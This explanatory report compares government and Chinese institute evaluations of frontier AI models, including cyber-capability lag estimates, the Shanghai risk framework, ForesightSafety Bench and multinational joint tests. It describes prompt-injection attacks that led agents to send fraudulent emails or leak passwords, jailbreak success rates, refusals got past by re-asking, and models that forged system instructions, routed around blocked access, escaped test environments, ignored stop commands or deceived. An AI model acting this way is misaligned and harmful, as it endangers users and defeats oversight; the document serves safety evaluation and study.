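A Chinese developer is unlikely to switch off its filters at a British institute's request, but if the model is open-weight, the institute can run it without those filters itself.

UK AISI used this freedom in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study compared two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier American models that were available only through their developers. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. For each Chinese model, UK AISI then found the older American model with the most similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

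At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it nearly seven months behind. These comparisons give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

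The headline figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's performance. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best of its time. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. The institute also made no special effort to maximise the Chinese models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

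A cheaper model lets an attacker make many more attempts. A full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards made little difference. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers mostly got past this by asking again.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. After American developers release a model with a new offensive ability, British companies have perhaps half a year to repair their systems before anyone can use a model with similar ability without monitoring. This estimate may not hold for the most recent advances. The two Chinese models had caught up with American models from February 2026 and earlier, but UK AISI could not predict when an open-weight model would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

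Even when institutes test a model without the developer's consent, they depend on the developer's decision to publish it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a first assessment on 23 July, but could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign institutes would lose their best way to examine Chinese AI, and they have no agreements with those developers that would give them access instead.

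### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. These evaluations are a small part of the centre's testing.

| Chinese model | Published | What CAISI tested | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
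| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics, plus censorship | 40% on a standard hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability, cyber, safeguards | Overall level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025); cyber level of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
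| Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber only | Step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the best American models |

The first of these reports, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covers security, price, popularity and politics as well as ability. To measure security, CAISI's testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read while doing a job for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models, and in the simulation some sent fraudulent emails or handed over passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese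 Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rests on a method from educational testing. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and then looked up when an American model had first reached DeepSeek's level. The answer was GPT-5, from about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

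This estimate depends on which tasks it includes. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, and the gap differs greatly between them. The two models were within a few percentage points of each other in mathematics, so a test made up mostly of mathematics would have shown almost no gap. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks on CAISI's hacking benchmark and DeepSeek V4 solved 32%, a figure that CAISI had to estimate from a subset.

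DeepSeek's own technical report used different benchmarks, on which V4 was roughly level with American models only two months older. According to CAISI, the results differ because V4 does worse on tasks that DeepSeek did not report, some of them private. To address the suspicion that it had chosen benchmarks unfavorable to V4, CAISI noted that it had fixed its list before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it was running the model correctly.

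### Safety or national competition

One reason to think these reports serve national competition is how the US government presented them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first one as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) opened with the same contrast. Several of CAISI's measures, such as price and number of downloads, are relevant to market share but have little to do with catastrophic risk. CAISI describes even its work with allied institutes partly in competitive terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

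Some Chinese commentators see American risk assessments in general as a pretext. In September 2026 the journal Wenhua Zongheng translated a report in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In their introduction, which appeared in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the journal's editors argued that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. The proposed deadline gives their argument some support, because 72 hours is too short for a careful test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was finished 22 days after the model came out.

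The best reply to the critics is that CAISI has published results that do not help sell American models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking a higher score than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2 and described the model's security record as mixed and potentially better than that of other Chinese open-weight models.

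CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at the level of Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion with its own short tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so this is a weaker check than confirmation by a neutral or Chinese tester. But the British government has much less to gain than the American government from a flattering picture of American AI, and CAISI's figures on ability are probably sound.

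The choice of what to test and publish is easier to criticise than the measurements. The results on hijacked agents are useful to anyone who runs a DeepSeek model, including Chinese companies, and a safety researcher in Beijing could use them without accepting Lutnick's conclusions. The results on censorship and downloads belong to a different argument. The reports use American models mainly as a standard of comparison. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 assessment does not name the leading American models. Those models averaged 76.2% on a test of writing working attacks, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, so if the purpose is to warn the public about dangerous abilities, there is more reason to warn them about the American models.

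American politicians have complained that CAISI does too little against China. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on censorship. He called this a "critical gap" and asked whether the tests would resume. He also cited press reports that CAISI had been kept from publishing some assessments and had removed documents about its agreements with developers. If those reports are right, the published results cover only some of CAISI's assessments, and outsiders cannot tell who chose them or why.

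The estimates of China's lag easily turn into the score in a race, and they differ widely:

- UK AISI's study gives 4 to 7 months for cyber-attacks, and CAISI gives about 8 months for general ability.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions up to nine months.
- The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model trails by only 3%.

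The last figure comes from a single public benchmark on which the leading American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. A difference in percentage points cannot be converted into months, and a test on which every good model does well understates the gaps between them. The figures could all be correct, since they measure different things.

Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that better measurement will not settle Washington's fears about China catching up. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet many people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. In her view, nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough, so fear determines how people interpret the results. This makes trusted measurements less likely to calm a rivalry by themselves, but they can still correct a specific false belief, for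 instance that a new Chinese model has overtaken the American ones in hacking.

### What the tests miss

All of these comparisons count the time between public releases. They leave out models that a company has finished but not released, so the real gap between American and Chinese laboratories could be larger or smaller than the published lag. Pre-deployment access reduces this problem only for the developers that grant it and the versions they share. For example, UK AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview changed within weeks when the institute received a newer version of the model.

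Open weights also reveal little about how a developer made a model. A tester can run the model and study its inner workings, but cannot tell what data the developer used, what problems it noticed or which ones it decided to ignore. Without the training records, it is hard to know whether a model solved a public test or memorized the answers. Test scores also cannot settle the accusation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, because that would take records from both the Chinese and American companies.

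The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is a fair concern, and it applies to American models as well. A model might behave well in every test but badly in a situation that no tester thought of, or in response to a hidden trigger that someone trained it to react to.

Developers' internal use of models is the most serious omission. Developers run their most capable models inside the company, often before anyone outside has seen them and sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face. After the July incident, UK AISI warned that agents used this way can cause harm even without a malicious user. Testing a model shows an institute how it behaves on the institute's own tasks. To learn what hundreds of copies are doing on a company's internal systems, the institute would need the company's logs and accident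 reports, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to demand.

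## What Chinese state-backed institutes test and publish

Chinese state-backed institutes test both American and Chinese models, and some publish long reports in English. The broadest tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and from a group around the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the Beijing city government. Their publications give a fair idea of their competence, but their independence is harder to judge, especially for the Shanghai laboratory, because it also builds models.

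### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, at the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The risks it covers include AI research that escapes human control. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, also warned about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

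The framework's thresholds are red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings defined as concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. It derives the scenarios from where a model is running (the deployment environment), who or what would cause the harm (the threat source) and what the model would need to be able to do (the enabling capability).

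A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

A red line is an outcome in the world, so laboratory tests can't directly show that a model has crossed it. They can show that a model has the abilities a yellow-line scenario requires, but anything beyond that is a matter of judgement. Having a yellow line as well as a red one provides a warning while there is still time to act.

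Framework 2.0, the later version, keeps the red and yellow lines and organizes the work into six stages, from identifying a risk to governing it. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of Framework 2.0's procedures assume the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. "Controlled deployment" therefore means little for an open-weight model. Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly produced the 2026 paper as a supplement for open-weight models, so at least one leading Chinese developer has found the framework worth adapting.

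### From a hacking test to a zone

The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in an accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Nine of the models were American, eight were Chinese and one was French, and all were available by 10 July 2025. Cyber-attacks, one of the seven risk areas, illustrate how the laboratory uses test results to assign a zone.

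The evaluation separates two dangers. A model may help a human attacker ("uplift"), or it may carry out a whole attack by itself ("autonomy"). In the uplift scenario, an attacker with some knowledge uses an AI agent to exploit known weaknesses more efficiently. The 40 challenges come from CyBench, a public collection of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. As in the British tests, the agent runs commands on a virtual computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, until it finds the flag or fails. A separate autonomy test requires the model to analyse a weakness and then produce a working attack.

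The laboratory also measures the abilities behind the performance. For this it uses 12 general benchmarks in fields such as coding and mathematics, and four public question sets on computer security and operations, which together contain roughly 69,000 questions. To combine them, it first rescales every benchmark score *s*:

s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores of any model in the comparison. The weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. The capability score is then

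C = ½ × (average s′ on the general benchmarks) + ½ × (average s′ on the security benchmarks).

GAIA, one of the general benchmarks, tests everyday assistant tasks such as web research. Scores ranged from 4.9% for a small Llama model to 61.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 50.3%, so its rescaled score is (50.3 − 4.9) / (61.2 − 4.9), or about 0.81.

A model's capability score depends on which other models are tested with it. If the laboratory added a model that scored 90%, DeepSeek's score would drop from 0.81 to 0.53, although its capability would be unchanged. The score can therefore rank models within one report, but it cannot be used to track progress between reports, and it has no fixed relation to what a human attacker can do. A yellow line needs a fixed standard, which has to come from the attack scenarios and the tests built on them.

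No model crossed the yellow line for cyber-attacks, so all 18 were in the green zone for that risk.

The agents in the Shanghai hacking challenges had unrestricted internet access and could install any software. When UK AISI gave its agents internet access in July 2026, some of them targeted real people and organisations. The Shanghai tests used 2025 models, which were much weaker, but anyone repeating the tests with current models would have good reason to read the British incident report first.

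### What the laboratory found

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the seven risk areas in February 2026. The table gives the 2025 zones and the main additions.

| Risk area | What the 2025 tests looked for | Zone in 2025 | New in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Solving hacking challenges; attacking without human help | Green for all models | 17 more attack scenarios, for 32 environments in total |
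| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of dangerous requests | Possibly yellow for most models | – |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Yellow for most models | Ten newer models; training to make models harder to manipulate |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Green for most models, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
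| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | Green for all models | Agents that build up their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Green for most models, yellow for some reasoning models | A scenario in which the agent is under constant threat of termination |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone | – |

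(A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.)

The biological and chemical result matters most for catastrophic risk, but it is also the least certain. The laboratory said it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests to say more. That is reasonable, because a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and question sets alone cannot show how much it would help.

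The framework calls for controlled deployment of models with yellow results, such as those for persuasion, but 13 of the 18 models tested were open-weight and already public. The laboratory's verdict came too late to affect how their developers released them.

The trend worried the laboratory more than the zones did. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber-attacks, persuasion and collusion.

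For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues tested an entirely new set of 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No DeepSeek model was tested, although the text still lists DeepSeek among the model families in the study, probably a remnant of the earlier version. In the hacking challenges, the agents solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The finding on long planning was soon outdated, as Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated network attack two months later.

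The findings from the training experiments will probably stay relevant for longer. When misaligned examples made up as little as 1% to 5% of a model's training data, the model also became dishonest in areas unrelated to those examples. Agents that could store memories and write their own tools picked up unsafe shortcuts and reused dangerous tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The team also observed agents built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting there did not necessarily make them less safe.

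Liu and colleagues also tested remedies, which the first version did not do. In one, an attacking model and a defending model play against each other, and the defender gets better at repairing weaknesses in a system. In another, extra training reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62% without making the models less capable. This second remedy seems to protect models from manipulation, for instance by other models, but would do less to protect people from being manipulated.

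The 2025 summary table gave a zone for nearly every test. The 2026 table, abstract and introduction give none, so readers have to search the report to find out whether any risk has moved from green to yellow. This is a step backwards, since the zones are the part of the framework that a minister or a foreign institute could use most easily. Concordia AI now runs a risk monitor separate from the laboratory's reports. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

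### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing group took a wider view of what counts as a risk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that covers 20 broad areas and 94 narrower risks. Most of its authors belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or both. They thought earlier tests, including the Shanghai ones they discuss, focused too much on known hazards and relied too heavily on existing datasets.

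Seven of the 20 areas concern basic safety, such as privacy, hate speech, help with crimes and whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Five concern newer or larger risks: robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risk. The other eight are fields where AI is used, such as medicine, finance and government services.

Much of the testing measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The team tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and ranked 18 of them.

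Anthropic's Claude models came out safest overall. The DeepSeek and GPT models were level with them or close behind, while the Gemini and Llama models were less stable under attack. The Llama models seemed safe when testers asked for harmful content directly. With jailbreaks, their attack success rate rose at least several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude, while Claude's sometimes fell.

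The researchers at Chinese state institutions ranked an American company first, which is evidence of the group's independence. But they rated DeepSeek much more favorably than CAISI did in its September 2025 report, which found DeepSeek far easier to jailbreak than the American models. The two results do not contradict each other, because the Beijing group tested a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and used its own set of attacks. DeepSeek may have improved, or one of the tests may have been easier to pass. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right only if both institutes ran the same prompts on the same version.

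Nearly all the models did well on basic safety and in the fields of application. They did much worse on agents, science, robots, manipulation and existential risk. In agent tasks, some pursued their goal so rigidly that they ignored human commands to stop. In strategy games, models deceived other players without being told to. Tong and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers have trained their models for years against the older, better-defined risks and have hardly begun on the newer ones.

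Tong and colleagues are less convincing when they infer that the pursuit of reasoning ability often "inevitably" reduces safety. They base this on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, which was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. One pair of models can't establish a general tendency, and DeepSeek may simply have put less effort into making the special version safe.

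The benchmark is also a limited guide to catastrophic risk. An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but its answers may be useless. UK AISI's cyber tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and a good assessment needs both kinds of test. The overall ranking covers 20 areas, only one of which is catastrophic and existential risk, so a model can rank near the top even if it does badly in that area. Because the ranking is relative, it also doesn't show whether even the safest model is safe enough to release.

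The institute has a way to reach officials. On 30 September 2026 its director, Zeng Yi, wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Communist Party cadres, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is certain to be controllable. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl and called on countries to define red lines together. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described the article in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* and thought many of its ideas would be new to *Study Times* readers.

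### Official testing bodies

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is closer to the developers than either research group. In early 2025, its main work on frontier safety was following up on commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The companies had promised, among other things, to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously and allow more outside oversight. CAICT asked them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT also pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety policies and encouraged the companies to share their own methods of assessing risk.

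Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious. That may be right, but Concordia AI works with Chinese institutions and has reason to be generous. If the companies complied, CAICT knows more about how they test their models than any foreign institute does. But CAICT asked for descriptions of tests, and the companies could choose what to send. It wanted the material to compile good practice for the industry, which it can do without publishing any company's results. The commitments also put less weight than the Seoul commitments on defining when a risk becomes unacceptable, a gap the Shanghai red and yellow lines are meant to fill.

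Standards committees are preparing for more formal testing. In January 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafted a list of 24 existing and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, risk assessment and benchmarks. A committee of the industry ministry planned its own set, to be ready in two to three years. At the pace UK AISI measured for hacking in February 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double five to eight times in that period. A standard that names particular tests would be out of date by the time it was published, so standards that describe how to build and run a test will be more useful.

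Officials have also called for an "AI safety assessment system". Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a growing number of Chinese organisations evaluate AI safety, but that the science of measurement is still immature in China, as elsewhere. It considers better evaluation critical to making China's frontier models safer without heavy-handed regulation.

### How the methods compare with UK AISI's

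The Shanghai laboratory ran its general tests of agents with Inspect, the free evaluation software that UK AISI developed. This required no negotiation. Sharing the software makes it easier for either side to repeat the other's tests, because it fixes many details that otherwise differ, such as how an agent receives the results of its commands. The laboratory allowed each agent 75 messages per task and counted a GAIA question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A British tester who used the same settings should get similar scores.

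UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory differ most in their access to models. UK AISI gets some models before release and can have the developers' filters switched off. The Shanghai laboratory used closed American models through the same commercial interfaces as any customer, with whatever safeguards the developers had in place. A green zone for one of these models may therefore reflect its safeguards more than its abilities. Even DeepSeek's open-weight models ran on a vendor's servers. The laboratory's own equipment for the tests was eight A100 graphics processors, probably too few for models of that size.

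Both versions of the Shanghai report cover only models that had already been released. The laboratory might get earlier access to Chinese models through personal contacts or official pressure, but it has no known agreement like those between UK AISI and American developers.

UK AISI also compares models with human experts more often. An official without technical training can understand its time horizons, while the Shanghai capability score compares models only with one another. Zones are also easy to understand, but a model's zone depends on where the laboratory sets the thresholds.

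The Chinese groups compare well on disclosure. The Shanghai reports describe the test environments, the agents' tools and the formulas in detail, and they rely heavily on public benchmarks. The Beijing group put its benchmark online. This makes the Chinese results easier for outsiders to check than those from UK AISI's private tasks, but a developer may have trained its model on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

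### Builder and judge

The Shanghai laboratory builds models, writes the thresholds and decides which models cross them. OpenAI and Anthropic do the same for their own models, but the laboratory also judges its competitors' models.

The state-backed developer left its own models out of both reports' safety comparisons. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is an odd omission in a framework intended for developers.

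A subtler problem is that the laboratory had reasons to avoid placing any model in the red zone. If it announced that models of a certain ability had crossed a red line, its own framework would require developers, including the laboratory itself, to suspend work on them. The announcement would also displease officials who want Chinese AI to advance quickly. The finding that no model had crossed a red line was therefore convenient for everyone involved. It was probably also correct, at least for 2025, since that year's models were far less capable than today's.

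Several results suggest that the laboratory was not simply protecting the industry. It put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, would not declare models safe on biological and chemical weapons, and reported that newer models were getting worse in three areas. Its experience as a developer probably helped with some of the work, such as the experiments with contaminated training data.

Replication by outside institutes could make up for much of the missing independence. Most of the models in the 2025 report are open-weight and many of the tests are public, so a foreign institute could rerun a sample and check whether it gets the same zones. Co-author Zhou Bowen's Tsinghua University web page lists the report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any.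 A published replication by one of them would be stronger evidence than this claim.

### How much Chinese developers disclose

Chinese AI companies are less open than the research institutes. Colville says Chinese developers have "an opacity problem" because many withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. He asks whether the public would find out if a Chinese company had an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026, when agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

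Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public. Colville also points to a list of software weaknesses found by Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the list on its website, saying that all the weaknesses were already public, but the list later disappeared. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Even a developer that wants to inform the public may therefore lose the means to do so.

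Chinese AI companies have openly reported unwanted behavior by their own models in technical papers. DeepSeek reported that its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and found another route to the code-sharing site GitHub after testers had denied it access. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported agents that used whatever network access they had to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot AI wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems. In September 2026, a team at Alibaba published a comparison in which GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its test environment, though Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried.

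Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their models' behavior. MiniMax has written openly about models that cheat on mathematical proofs but has not said whether they try to escape. Moonshot AI did not mention that its model, Kimi K3, tended to look for answers outside the test. Frontier Security, an American start-up, noticed this in August when it tested the model in an environment that accidentally allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Open weights allow outside testers to find some of what a company leaves out.

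None of the papers reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident on someone else's systems, and no outside tester has found evidence of one. Perhaps this has not happened, since Chinese models were some months behind the American ones and less capable agents may be easier to contain. But there would also be no public evidence if it had happened and the company had told only the authorities.

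Colville acknowledges that American law does not guarantee public disclosure either. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim before OpenAI published its own account. An American victim can go public without asking anyone, but Colville considers disclosure by victims less reliable in China, where the amount of public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. A Chinese institute that wanted to warn foreign colleagues about an accident would first have to hear about it from a company or an official, and might then need permission to pass it on.

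## What joint tests across countries did and found

CAISI and the Beijing group disagreed about how easily DeepSeek's models can be jailbroken, perhaps partly because their tests differed. Members of the Network have tried to find out how much such differences matter by running the same tests on the same models in several countries. They have published three of these exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. All three were mainly about testing methods, and the institutes cautioned readers against drawing strong conclusions from the scores.

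### The first attempts, in late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, the American and British institutes each tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), it was the first time the two had shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests. The tests covered biological, cyber and software abilities as well as safety. They were only loosely joint, since the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". This gave a fuller picture of the model, but it meant the institutes could not check each other's scores.

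The Network's pilot did allow such a check. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it in October and November 2024, with advice from the other members, for discussion at the first meeting in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents answers. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. NIST acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models, but the institutes wanted to practise working together, which did not require a hard test.

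Their technical staff met every week and wrote down the settings they chose. They also used two different evaluation programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
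| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length, which can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches a result, and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

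On SQuAD2.0, each team wrote its own prompt to see how much the prompt affected the score. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score was more than 9 points above the British one, far outside the margins of error.

Both scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American one is closer to what the model can do for someone who puts in some effort. The American score matters more for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will put in the effort. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompts. They also discussed registering test designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

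Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in other languages. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers.

Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, called the Claude test and the pilot the first real signs of collaboration since the institutes began. He also noted concerns about the American institute's future. These proved reasonable, because although the institute survived, it did not take part in the Network's third exercise.

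### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for the main part of the exercise, which covered safeguards. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, mostly by correcting machine translations.

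Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Another language model, the "judge", then labelled each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not. Native speakers at the institutes checked the same answers, and their label was final where it differed from the judge's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and all stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

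In several languages, annotators saw models warn that a request was illegal and then help anyway, a pattern the averages don't show. In French, one model explained that removing a security tag from a shirt without the shop's permission was illegal, then suggested using a strong magnet. The judge often mistook the warning for a refusal and passed the answer.

A model can appear safe in a language because it handles that language poorly. When asked in Farsi about creating malware, one model gave general information on software development and did not mention malware. The answer was harmless, but it may reflect poor understanding more than caution. In French, a model passed one jailbreak test only because it decoded the hidden question incorrectly.

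Some prompts also didn't test what they were meant to in another country. One was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team noted that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models rarely answered Cantonese prompts fully in Cantonese, and one replied entirely in English half the time.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Vij and colleagues do not cover. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain led this part and ran the tests, France contributed one of its internal benchmarks, and Japan and South Korea translated other benchmarks.

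### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third exercise, from July 2025, and the United States is not among them. The exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on hacking.

For the first part, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent ran on a large closed model ("Model A") and the other on a smaller open-weight one ("Model B"). Both had fake tools for actions such as reading files, sending emails and transferring money, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy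 to get wrong, such as publishing some tweets, one of which contained a password.

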